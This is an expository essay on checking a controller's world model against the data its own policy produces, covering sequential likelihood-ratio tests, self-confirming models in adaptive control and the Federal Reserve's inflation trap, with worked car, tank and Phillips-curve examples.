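# Testing a world model on data produced by its own controller

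## What a running system's data can say about its model

Many control systems choose their actions using a model of what they control. An autopilot uses equations for how the aircraft responds to the rudder, and a central bank sets interest rates using equations for how prices respond to them. Here, a *world model* is a rule that gives the probability of the next state for each current state and action. The *mechanism* is the true probability, which the model is meant to match. The *policy*, which engineers call the controller, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions.

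People use such models mostly to predict the effects of actions that nobody has taken yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, requires the world model to predict how any output the AI might produce would affect the world. Any proof of safety then holds for the model, and Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that a mismatch between the model and the world can void it. So it makes sense to keep checking the model while the system runs, and the system's own log is the obvious data to use.

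Testing the model on the log is difficult because the policy determined what went into it. Engineers call records *closed-loop data* when the system that produced them was choosing its actions in response to its own measurements.

### A car that never brakes hard

Take a car whose model is right about everything except hard braking on a wet road. There the model predicts an average deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the truth is 6. Individual stops scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. (The numbers are invented, but the error would matter: from 100 kilometres per hour the car needs about 9 metres more to stop than the model predicts.)

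Suppose this car follows a cautious policy that keeps long following distances and never brakes hard. A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often each state-action pair occurs under it, and here the pair "wet road, hard braking" has frequency zero. The pairs that the deployed policy produces are *on-policy* and all others are *off-policy*, so the model's one error is entirely off-policy. The car can drive for ten years and every prediction will fit the log as well as a perfect model's would. The model is then *unfalsified*, meaning that no data have contradicted it yet, but it is still wrong about hard braking on wet roads. That error will matter when a child runs into the road and the car has to brake hard in the wet, or when an engineer uses the model to approve a new policy with shorter following distances.

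Real cars have a very similar problem. A tyre's grip depends on the slip ratio, which measures how much the speed of the tyre's surface differs from the speed of the car. Grip rises with slip to a peak, then falls. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles* that ordinary driving mostly keeps the slip ratio below 0.05, short of the peak, so methods that passively use driving data yield mostly lower bounds on the available grip. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, describes friction as only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force. Ojala's method uses only the high-slip moments of a recorded drive as friction measurements and interpolates between them.

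### The evidence rate

How quickly can a log expose a wrong model? That depends on how wrong the model is at each pair of state and action, and on how often the pair comes up. The standard measure of the first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true mechanism $p^*$ and the model $\hat p$:

$$D(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p^*(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{p^*(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)}$$

This measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between each possible next state's true probability and its probability under the model, then averages over next states as often as they really occur. It is zero when the model and the truth agree exactly, and large when the model gives a low probability to states that occur often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

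For two bell curves of the same width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) use this formula in their examples in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. The car's model is off by one standard deviation, so each hard braking on a wet road contributes 0.5 nats on average, which means it typically multiplies the evidence against the model by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

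The *evidence rate* is this divergence averaged over the visitation distribution $d_\pi$ of the policy $\pi$:

$$I(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,D(s,a)$$

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, proved that an average of this kind limits how quickly any valid test can detect a wrong model. Their result applies to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. State-action pairs form such a chain when the policy is fixed. If a test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, its expected time to detect a wrong model is at least $\log(1/\alpha)/I(\pi)$ minus a constant that does not depend on $\alpha$. The constant is zero for independent observations, and *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derives this simpler bound.

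Suppose the car brakes hard on a wet road once in 1,000 steps, and its operators accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The alarm threshold is then $\log 20$, or about 3.0 nats. The evidence rate is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 nats per step, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.0005 = 6,000 steps. With one-second steps, that is an hour and forty minutes of driving, with six hard brakings. If the car brakes hard once in 100,000 steps, the alarm takes 600,000 steps, or about a week of nonstop driving. If the car never brakes hard, the evidence rate is zero and the alarm never goes off.

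The 6,000 is an average, and individual cars can differ widely from it. After six hard brakings, the accumulated evidence averages 3 nats with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so one car might trigger the alarm after three brakings and another after fifteen.

### Why steered data do not cause false alarms

These numbers come from a sequential likelihood-ratio test, which needs a fixed model $\hat p$ and a rival $p_1$, an alternative model of the mechanism. The score $L$ starts at 1. At each step, the test multiplies $L$ by the probability that $p_1$ assigned to the observed outcome, divided by the probability that $\hat p$ assigned to it. The test raises an alarm when $L$ reaches $1/\alpha$, here 20.

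For the car, with 6 as the rival's average, a hard braking with deceleration $x$ adds $6.5-x$ to $\log L$. Suppose the first six decelerations are 6.2, 5.1, 6.9, 5.8, 5.7 and 6.1. The running total is then 0.3, 1.7, 1.3, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.2, and the sixth braking sets off the alarm.

The false-alarm probability does not rise when past data influence the actions. This holds if the policy brakes differently because of yesterday's measurements, or even because of the current value of $L$.

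The probability of the whole log is a product of terms for how the world moved and terms for how the policy chose actions. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, write it this way and let each action be any function of the recorded past, random or not. The policy's terms are the same whether the model or the rival is right, so they cancel in the ratio of the log's probabilities under the two.

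Next, hold the past and the latest action fixed, and suppose that the model is right. The expected value of the next factor is

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{p_1(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)}=\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)=1$$

This holds for every action, so it doesn't matter how the policy picked this one. On average $L$ neither grows nor shrinks, which makes it a *martingale*. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the same one-line calculation for independent data.

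The last step is Ville's inequality. $L$ is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin, makes only fair bets, never goes into debt and quits on reaching 20 coins. Fair bets cannot raise the expected fortune above one coin. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, that outcome alone would raise the expectation above one coin. So the chance is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a memorable version: the chance of *ever* doubling your money in a run of fair bets is at most 1 in 2.

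Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) stress in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the gambler may look at the score after every round and even switch to a different experiment for the next one. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) likewise allows the policy that collects the data to change with the data. The method also runs on real closed-loop trajectories. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bet in this way against a learned safety score, which is not supposed to rise on average while a learned controller acts. On a robot policy that works from images and language, the monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

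### Power depends on the actions

The guarantee covers only false alarms. It does not ensure *power*, the probability that the test raises an alarm when the model is wrong. As long as the car brakes gently, the model and the rival give identical predictions, so every factor equals 1 and $L$ stays at 1. The test then never raises an alarm, which satisfies the guarantee but leaves any error in the model undetected.

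A tester who could choose the actions would do far better, and Nitinawarat and Veeravalli study that case. Their optimal policy picks actions that maximise the averaged divergence from the closest competing hypothesis. It also acts at random at increasingly rare moments, so that it cannot get stuck on an early wrong guess about which hypothesis is true. For the car, this would mean braking hard on a wet road at every step, which would cut the expected time from 6,000 steps to about six.

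However, a system's dynamics limit which visitation distributions are possible, since a stopped car, for example, cannot brake. The purpose of the trip limits them further. Sethi and colleagues criticize earlier lower bounds on these grounds because they treat the visiting frequencies as free. The best choice would then put all the weight on the single most revealing state, which a tester who only watches cannot do. Liang and colleagues found a practical compromise between watching passively and choosing states freely. Their automated vehicles deliberately accelerate and brake hard during trips without cargo, under the constraint that no collision may follow even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

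The controller's actions limit the power of any test, and the choice of alternative hypothesis determines how close a test comes to that limit. A badly chosen test can therefore miss a model error even when the actions would reveal it. Kurečka and colleagues use a toy world in which an agent steps left or right along a line, and the model gives every intended step a 75% chance of success (their version allows a margin around that figure). Suppose a wind blows to the right, so that steps to the right succeed 95% of the time and steps to the left 55%. If the policy goes both ways equally often, the overall success rate is still 75%, and a monitor that only tallies successes will not detect the error. A likelihood-ratio test that accounts for direction and uses the true wind as its alternative gains about 0.12 nats of evidence per step and needs about 25 steps to detect it.

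### Two ways to lose the guarantee

The argument above assumed that actions depend only on the recorded past and perhaps some independent randomness. This assumption fails under *hidden confounding*, where actions also depend on unrecorded information that affects the outcome.

Suppose the car's model is now correct, and hard braking on wet roads does average 7. A human driver does the braking, and brakes hard mainly on seeing standing water, where stops average 6. The log records only "wet", so its hard stops will average close to 6, and the test will eventually reject the correct model. The proof fails at the step that set the expected factor to 1, because the action now gives information about the water. The test can also pass a wrong model. If the true average were 6, but the driver braked hard only where the road looked grippy, the logged stops might average 7, as the model predicts.

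The test result is still correct for the log, since the decelerations that follow a recorded hard braking do differ from the prediction. But this difference doesn't justify a claim about the effect of braking. Medical records have the same weakness wherever a doctor acted on information missing from the chart.

The guarantee also requires both sets of probabilities to be fixed before the outcome they score is known, and refitting on the test data violates this requirement. For example, the six brakings that set off the alarm average 5.97. If an engineer changes the model's figure from 7 to 5.97 and reruns the test on the same six, the model is certain to pass against any rival with a bell curve of the same width, because 5.97 is the best possible fit to those data.

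Refitting the rival causes the opposite problem. If the tester keeps the model at 7 but resets the rival's average after each braking to the average of all stops so far, then $\log L$ becomes $\tfrac{n}{2}(\bar x-7)^2$ after $n$ brakings with average $\bar x$. Given enough brakings, this crosses any threshold even when the model is correct.

Estimation can continue during a test without invalidating it. Ramdas and colleagues describe tests that re-estimate the rival at every step from earlier data alone, so the martingale argument still holds. Sethi and colleagues estimate from the same transitions they score, and compensate with an alarm threshold that rises with the logarithm of the number of visits to each state. A refitted model can be tested again on new data, with $L$ reset to 1, but each restart adds its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so twenty restarts could produce one false alarm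 on average.

A model fitted to finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong somewhere, so a test of that model alone will eventually raise an alarm, and the alarm will be uninformative. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test a set of models around the estimate, and their monitor raises an alarm only when the data provide evidence against every model in the set.

### Three changes that look alike in a log

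Suppose the test has raised no alarms for a year. The operators then install new driving software across the fleet, and prediction errors rise. At least three things could have happened.

The new policy may visit new states even though neither the roads nor the model has changed. It keeps shorter gaps and brakes hard more often, so it encounters an error that the model already had.

Alternatively, the tyres may have worn down, or the road authority may have laid a smoother surface. Each of these is an *exogenous change*, one that would have happened under any policy.

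The world may also have reacted to the policy. For example, other drivers may have noticed that the cars it controls now leave less room, and begun to follow and cut in differently, so the same gap and the same pressure on the pedal lead to a different next state. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity, and writes the policy as a subscript on the mechanism to show that the mechanism depends on the policy. A prediction or model is *performative* if using it changes the data it is meant to predict.

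The formula for the evidence rate shows why new visits, wear and reaction are hard to tell apart in a log. New visits change the weights $d_\pi(s,a)$, while wear and reaction both change the mechanism inside $D(s,a)$, and an average prediction error mixes the two kinds of change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) makes the same distinctions with hospital examples. A triage system may change which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms mean. An ageing population changes the data regardless of any model. A warning of readmission may trigger care that prevents the readmission, which changes the relation between a patient's features and the outcome.

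Mixtures are the normal case. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time $t$ as

$$(1-w_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+w_t P_t$$

where $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution that the deployed model $\theta$ brings about, $P_t$ drifts for outside reasons, and $w_t$ is the outside share (the letter $w$ replaces theirs). A log from one deployment contains only the sum.

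An *invariance test* distinguishes new visits from a changed mechanism by checking whether a given pair of state and action has the same next-state frequencies before and after the update. The pair must occur in both periods. The cautious car never braked hard before the update, so the test can't be applied to the pair that matters most.

Wear is harder to tell apart from other drivers' reactions to the new policy, because the date and the policy changed together. The operators could test for this by leaving the old software on half the cars. If the same change appears in both halves at the same state-action pairs, its cause is probably outside the policy; if it appears only in the updated cars, other drivers are probably reacting to them. However, drivers who cannot tell the two halves apart will treat them alike, so their reaction will look like a change in the world. Running the old and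 new software in separate towns would avoid this problem, provided that the roads and weather stay comparable.

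## A regulator that settles on a wrong model

The cautious car's model was fixed, so more driving could not improve it. Many controllers instead re-estimate their model as data arrive. A wrong model can still persist indefinitely, even if the world never changes, because the controller uses its current model to choose the actions that produce the data for the next estimate.

The usual scheme is called *certainty equivalence*. At each step the controller fits a model to everything it has recorded, works out the policy that would be best if that model were exactly true, follows that policy, and records the result. It never takes an action just to find out whether the model is right.

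Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed this scheme for a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one. Each candidate $\alpha$ has its own policy $\varphi(\alpha)$, and the controller always follows the policy of the candidate with the highest likelihood. They proved that the estimate converges to some candidate $\alpha^*$ that predicts the true transition probabilities under its own policy $\varphi(\alpha^*)$. Its predictions may be wrong under other policies, so $\alpha^*$ need not be the true model. A wrong model that is correct about everything its own policy visits is *self-confirming* (economists have a related idea, self-confirming equilibrium). Its evidence rate is zero for as long as the controller uses it.

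### A worked example

A regulator tries to hold some quantity $x$, say the deviation of a tank's temperature from its target, near zero by applying a correction $u$. Let the true system be

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$$

where the noise $w_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The cost is the long-run average of $x^2+u^2$, so both deviations and corrections are expensive. For linear systems with a quadratic cost like this one, the best policy has the form $u=-kx$, and the number $k$ is the *gain*.

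The controller knows that the system has the form $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$, but it has to estimate $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in reality. Suppose its current estimates are $a=0.747$ and $b=0.368$. The best policy for that model is $u=-0.4x$, and the model then predicts an average next state of $(0.747-0.4\times0.368)x=0.6x$. The real system gives $(1-0.4)x=0.6x$. (The coefficients are rounded; the exact ones match exactly.)

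The predicted cost also matches the observed cost. If the next state is $0.6x$ plus noise, the variance $v$ of the state settles where $v=0.36v+1$, which gives $v=1.5625$. The average of $x^2+u^2$ is then $1.16\times1.5625$, or about 1.81. The controller's model predicts this same cost and implies that no policy can do better, but the true optimum is $u=-0.618x$, with a cost of 1.62.

This wrong model isn't a freak. To build one for another gain, consider a slightly larger correction at state $x$. It changes the cost of the correction itself, and it also changes the next state and hence all later costs. At the optimum the two effects cancel, which requires

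$$k=b\,P\,f$$

where $f$ is the factor in "next state $=fx$" and $P$ measures how expensive a deviation is in the long run. With noise of variance 1, $P$ equals the average cost. For $k=0.4$ the condition reads $0.4=b\times1.81\times0.6$, so $b=0.368$, and $a$ follows from $a-0.4b=0.6$. The same recipe gives a self-confirming model for every gain between 0 and 1 except 0.618, where it returns the truth:

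| Gain | $a$ | $b$ | Next state, predicted and observed | Cost, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.087 | 0.8x | 2.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.747 | 0.368 | 0.6x | 1.81 |
| 0.618 (truth) | 1 | 1 | 0.382x | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 2.073 | 2.341 | 0.2x | 1.71 |

A controller can settle on such a model by chance. In the simplest case, it chooses between the true model and the model with gain 0.4. While it uses the true model, the two candidates predict $0.38x$ and $0.52x$, and evidence for the true model grows by an average of about 0.011 nats per step. The standard deviation of the evidence from a single step is about 0.15 nats, so a run of unlucky noise can put the wrong model ahead. If that happens, the controller switches to $u=-0.4x$. Both candidates then predict $0.6x$, so the likelihood ratio stops changing and the controller never switches back.

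By Ville's inequality, a true model with a 20-to-1 lead has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever losing that lead. But if the two models start level, a reversal is likely. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, cite Kumar's 1983 proof that least squares can converge to a false model with positive probability when the controller chooses from a finite set of linear systems.

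### An action the regulator never takes

At $x=0$ with $u=1$, the true average next state is 1.0, but the model predicts 0.37. This pair of state and action never appears in the log, because the controller $u=-0.4x$ always applies zero correction at $x=0$.

Suppose a safety argument requires a bound on the chance that $x$ exceeds 3 after this action. The model's estimate is 0.4%, but the true chance is 2.3%, more than five times as high. Another million steps would make the estimate of $a-0.4b$ more precise but provide no information about $b$ alone.

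The model correctly predicts everything that happens under $u=-0.4x$, including how often the deviation exceeds 3 in either direction (about 1.6% of steps). The log therefore supports a safety claim that the present controller may keep running as it does, but not one that covers a manual override, a backup controller or a new gain. Changing the gain to 0.618 would be the best improvement available, but the model predicts that it would *raise* the cost from 1.81 to 1.89. An engineer who checks proposed changes against the model would reject it.

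Taking the missing action, $u=1$ at $x=0$, would expose the error quickly. Each trial yields 0.2 nats on average, so about 15 would reach the 3.0 nats needed for an alarm at the 5% level. Adding a random test signal with variance 0.01 to every correction would take about 1,500 steps and would slightly reduce performance.

### When an undetected error does no harm

An engineer who only wants good control might not care whether $a$ and $b$ are right, since many different models lead to the same gain. Kumar (1984) titled a conference abstract *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?* "Self-tuning" means that the policy converges to the best one for the true system, whether or not the model converges to the truth.

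Polderman (1986), in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, answered it for quadratic costs by comparing two sets of models. The set $G$ contains the models that closed-loop data cannot tell apart from the truth while the controller uses the policy they recommend. The set $H$ contains the models that recommend the right policy. With $F(A,B)$ for the gain matrix that is optimal for the model $(A,B)$, and $(A_0,B_0)$ for the truth,

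$$G=\{(A,B):A+BF(A,B)=A_0+B_0F(A,B)\}$$

$$H=\{(A,B):F(A,B)=F(A_0,B_0)\}$$

(Polderman's $F$ includes the minus sign, so $F=-k$ in the tank example.)

An estimator can settle on a model in $G$, but the engineer wants one in $H$. Polderman showed that the two sets generically intersect only at the true model.

The tank shows why. A model in both sets recommends the gain 0.618 and correctly predicts the next state $0.382x$, so it also predicts the correct cost, 1.618. The condition $k=bPf$ becomes $0.618=b\times1.618\times0.382$, which forces $b=1$ and therefore $a=1$. A model elsewhere in $H$, such as $a=1.45$ and $b=2$, produces perfect control but predicts a next state of $0.21x$ where the controller observes $0.38x$. The data contradict this model, so the estimator may well replace it with one that doesn't work.

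Polderman credits the one-dimensional case to a 1985 paper by Lin, Kumar and Seidman. The word "generically" allows for an exception in discrete time. If the matrix $A_0$ is singular, meaning that some combination of the state variables has no effect on the next state, the sets can share other models.

The difficulty arises with quadratic cost but not with *pole placement*, in which the engineer prescribes how fast deviations should die out, for instance that the next state should average $0.5x$. The controller then uses the gain $k=(a-0.5)/b$, which makes its prediction $0.5x$ whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. If the data agree with this prediction, the real system is doing what the engineer prescribed, and only the right gain can achieve that. For example, a wrong model with $a=2$ and $b=3$ gives $k=0.5$, the same gain as the true values give.

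Polderman (1987), in *Adaptive Exponential Stabilization of a First Order Continuous-time System*, turned this observation into a working algorithm. The one difficulty is the division by $b$, so the algorithm applies large inputs for a while whenever the estimate of $b$ comes too close to zero. Polderman proved that this happens only finitely often. After the last such period, the controller needs no further excitation, and its policy converges to the right one even though the model generally doesn't converge to the true one.

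van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, extended the comparison to noisy systems. An undetected error is harmless there for pole placement and for minimum-variance control, which penalises deviations but not corrections. For quadratic cost it is harmless only in exceptional cases. In first-order systems, van Schuppen proved, pole placement and minimum variance are the only objectives with this property.

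However, "harmless" refers only to the assigned task. The pole-placement model with $b=3$ still predicts an average next state of 3 after $u=1$ at $x=0$, when the true average is 1. Good performance on the task is still little evidence that the model predicts the effect of that action correctly.

### Correcting pessimism without probing

All the wrong models in the table have a predicted cost above 1.62. Campi and Kumar explain why. If a model is self-confirming, the cost it predicts for its own policy equals the cost that the real system incurs under that policy. No policy can push the real system's cost below the true optimum, so a self-confirming model either overestimates the best achievable cost or gets it exactly right.

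An overly optimistic model, by contrast, gets found out. Suppose a model promises a cost of 1.5. The real system cannot deliver it under any policy, so its behaviour has to differ from the prediction, and the log will record the difference. This asymmetry suggests leaning towards optimism. Where ordinary least squares picks the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, Campi and Kumar's *cost-biased* estimator minimises

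$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\lVert x_s-Ax_{s-1}-Bu_{s-1}\rVert^2+\mu_t\,J(A,B)$$

where $J(A,B)$ is the best achievable cost if the model $(A,B)$ is true. The weight $\mu_t$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $\log t$. If it stopped growing, a wrong model with a large enough early lead could keep it forever. If it grew too fast, it could drown out what the data reveal about the closed loop.

In the choice between the truth and the model with gain 0.4, the difference between the two sums of squares stops changing once the controller uses the wrong model. The added term favours the truth by 0.19 for every unit of $\mu_t$, so it keeps growing and eventually outweighs that difference. The controller then switches policy because the true model predicts a lower cost and fits almost as well, without ever taking an action just to learn something. Data collected under the new policy can distinguish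 the two models.

Kumar and Becker introduced the bias in 1982 for Markov chains with finitely many candidate models. A mild bias is enough in that case because each wrong model can gain only a finite advantage over the true one. This argument fails for a continuous range of models, so Campi and Kumar instead used the fact that least squares converges to the truth in every direction about which information keeps accumulating. They proved that the long-run average cost equals the true optimum, and that the number of steps at which the gain is off by more than any fixed margin grows no faster than $\mu_t$.

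The proof assumes that the controller observes the full state, that the noise is Gaussian and that the true system lies inside a known bounded set. It also doesn't guarantee how quickly the true model overtakes a wrong one. If $\mu_t=\sqrt{\log t}$, which meets the growth conditions, and the wrong model's lead in the sum of squares is frozen at 0.5, the true model overtakes it after about 740 steps. If the lead is 1, which still corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, this takes about 300 billion steps. Multiplying $\mu_t$ by 10 would reduce both times to a handful of steps, but the theorem doesn't specify which multiple to choose.

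### When a controller has to explore

Recent work measures these schemes by their *regret*, the total cost over $T$ steps in excess of the best policy's. A regulator stuck at the gain of 0.4 adds 0.19 to its regret at each step, or roughly 194,000 over a million steps. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the schemes are meant to make regret grow more slowly than that.

A small random change to the estimate is enough to escape a self-confirming model. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2020), in *On adaptive Linear–Quadratic regulators*, proved that the set of such models has measure zero. For the tank, the set is a curve in the plane of possible values of $a$ and $b$, so a model picked at random would almost surely miss it. Certainty equivalence can still get stuck there, because the estimator doesn't pick at random, and once its estimate is on the curve, new data no longer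 contradict it. A random change moves the estimate off the curve and changes the gain, so the log then contains data from more than one policy.

*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) notes, in describing the usual practice, that the nudges have to shrink over time because they also add to the running cost. By a rough calculation, random corrections with variance $s^2$ add about $s^2$ to the cost of each step. After $T$ steps they leave a squared error of about $1/(Ts^2)$ in the gain, which adds a similar amount to the cost of each step. The sum is smallest when $s^2=1/\sqrt T$, which makes the total added cost over $T$ steps of order $\sqrt T$.

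Faradonbeh and colleagues achieved this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, by perturbing the estimates at increasingly rare updates. They conjectured that no method could do better. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that the square-root rate is the best possible in general when the whole system is unknown, and that simple random exploration achieves it.

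Prior knowledge can remove the need to explore. If the engineer already knows that $b=1$, the tank's observed response of $0.6x$ under $u=-0.4x$ gives $a=1$ at once, and the controller never adopts the wrong model. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a criterion for how much the controller needs to know beforehand. A change to the model is *invisible* if it leaves the closed-loop behaviour under the optimal policy unchanged, and controller identifiability holds if no small invisible change alters the optimal gain. In the worst case over systems close to a known starting model, regret grows like $\log T$ if the criterion holds at the starting model and like $\sqrt T$ if it fails, apart from a special case in which regret stays bounded.

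The tank fails the test. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) analyze the same kind of scalar system and attribute the failure to the penalty on corrections. Removing that penalty gives the minimum-variance case again. The best gain is then $a/b$, and small changes that the data can't reveal scale $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. They prove that when the criterion holds, certainty equivalence needs only a random-input warm-up of length proportional to $\log T$, after which its expected regret grows no faster than $\log^2T$.

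They illustrate this by simulating a cart that balances a pole, again with no penalty on corrections. A controller given the pole's length can calculate the proportions in which a push affects the cart's speed and the pole's rotation, but not how strong the motor is or how heavy the cart is. Over 700,000 steps, a controller given those proportions had regret consistent with the $\log^2T$ bound, while the regret of one that had to estimate them grew visibly faster.

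The criterion depends on the true system, which is unknown. Sometimes prior knowledge, such as the pole's length, is enough to show whether the criterion holds. But Vignola and colleagues also construct a family of systems in which the criterion holds for every member except one, and the best inputs shrink towards zero as the systems approach that one. The log then contains very little information about the unknown coefficient. No method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt T$ across the whole family, even if corrections carry no penalty.

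A safety argument may require exploration even where control does not. One of Liu's examples adds a second input to a regulator like the tank's. This input acts on a quantity whose present value has no effect on its next value, so any correction would be wasted and the best policy always leaves the input at zero. The controller's regret is logarithmic even though it never learns how strong the input is. If someone later has to predict what happens when the input is switched on, the log will contain no data on its effect.

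## The Federal Reserve's inflation model

Unlike a tank, an economy responds to the policy people expect as well as the policy actually carried out. Some economists use this to explain high US inflation in the 1970s. In their account, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, believed in a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and its policy kept producing data that fitted this belief.

The account relies on *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined for games in 1993. Each player's strategy must be best given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct at every point the game reaches. *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, also requires correct beliefs at the points the game doesn't reach. The regulator's self-confirming models are a one-player version of Fudenberg and Levine's concept.

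The losses can be large even in a simple game. In ultimatum bargaining, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer whose offer of half is accepted never learns whether a smaller offer would also have been accepted. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reports that proposers in laboratory experiments unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up by rejecting offers.

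### A trade-off that exists only for surprises

Thomas Sargent applied the idea to the Fed in a 1999 book, *The Conquest of American Inflation*. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, one of a series of online economics lectures, works through the book's simplest example. In the true economy,

$$U=5-(\pi-\pi^e)+v$$

where $U$ is the unemployment rate in percent, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation the public expects, and $v$ is a chance shock. The 5 is the *natural rate* of unemployment. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, while expected inflation has no effect. The public understands the bank's policy and forecasts inflation correctly on average, so no steady policy can keep unemployment below 5%.

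The bank doesn't know that expectations matter. It chooses a planned inflation rate, and the actual rate differs from the plan by a small random amount. The bank fits a straight line (a *Phillips curve*) that predicts unemployment $U$ from inflation $\pi$, and it tries to minimize the average of $U^2+\pi^2$.

Suppose the bank has planned 5% inflation for years and the public expects 5%. Actual inflation is 5.3% in some years and 4.7% in others. Nobody foresaw these misses, so unemployment averages 4.7% in the years of higher inflation and 5.3% in the years of lower inflation. The fitted line is $U=10-\pi$. Using this line, the bank calculates its loss from choosing inflation $\pi$ as $(10-\pi)^2+\pi^2$, which is lowest at $\pi=5$, so it keeps planning 5% inflation.

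The bank gains nothing from 5% inflation. Unemployment averages 5%, as it would under any steady policy, and the loss is $25+25=50$, ignoring the noise, which adds the same amount in every case. Under steady zero inflation, the public would expect zero inflation, unemployment would still average 5%, and the loss would be 25. But the bank's line predicts 10% unemployment at zero inflation, for a loss of 100.

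The bank's line is the true equation with $\pi^e$ set to 5. It is correct about everything in the log, and the evidence rate against it is zero. The bank's one mistake is to treat the constant 10 as a fact about the economy, when half of it is the inflation the public expects from the bank's policy.

A small random test signal was enough to expose a wrong model in the tank example, but it would not work here. If the bank secretly added random variation to inflation, the public could not expect it, and the fitted slope would again be $-1$. Even if the bank suddenly cut inflation to zero, unemployment would be 10%, as the bank predicted, for as long as the public kept expecting 5% inflation. The bank could expose the error only by making a cut that the public expects.

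Fudenberg and Levine describe another experiment that misleads in this way. Two countries attract a foreign investor by granting it monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. In the records, a country without monopolies therefore gets nothing, while a country with them has an average welfare of 3.3. But if both countries refused at once, the investor would stay and welfare per country would be 4.

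The bank can fall into its trap even when inflation and expected inflation both start at zero. Suppose it refits its line each time to data from its latest policy. The first line is $U=5-\pi$, so the bank chooses 2.5% inflation and predicts 2.5% unemployment. Once the public expects 2.5% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The new line is $U=7.5-\pi$, and the bank raises inflation to 3.75%, then to 4.375%, moving towards 5%. Each line along the way fails to fit the new data, but the bank just refits the intercept and never considers that its own policy moved it.

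High inflation alone would not prove that a bank held this false model, because a bank that knows the true equation can produce an identical record of inflation and unemployment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that such a bank can end up at the same 5% if it cannot commit to lower inflation in advance. Whenever the public expects less than 5%, the bank does better by creating more inflation than expected, and the public knows this, so it expects 5%.

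### How a run of luck can end the trap

*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studied a central bank that gives recent data more weight than old data, which makes sense if the economy might be changing. On average, the bank's estimates move towards the 5% equilibrium. But now and then a run of unusual shocks drives them away, and inflation quickly falls almost to zero. The paper calls this movement the *escape dynamics*.

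Suppose that for several periods the unemployment shock happens to cancel the effect of the gap between actual and planned inflation. In one period inflation is 5.3%, which should lower unemployment to 4.7%, but the shock adds 0.3 points and unemployment stays at 5%. In the next, inflation is 4.7%, and the opposite shock again leaves unemployment at 5%. Inflation and unemployment are unrelated in these data, so the bank's estimated slope moves from $-1$ towards zero. The bank now expects lower inflation to raise unemployment less than it did before, and it cuts its planned rate.

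That cut is the experiment the bank needed, because the public expects it and unemployment stays near 5% while inflation falls much further than it ever did by accident. These observations push the estimated slope even closer to zero, which leads to another cut. In QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture based on the paper, the slope goes from $-1$ to about $-0.02$ and inflation falls from 5% to 0.12%.

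In the simulations of Cho and colleagues, inflation doesn't stay low. While the bank holds it steady near zero, inflation again varies only by accident. As the data from the big cut count for less, these accidental changes bring the slope back towards $-1$, and inflation gradually climbs back to 5%.

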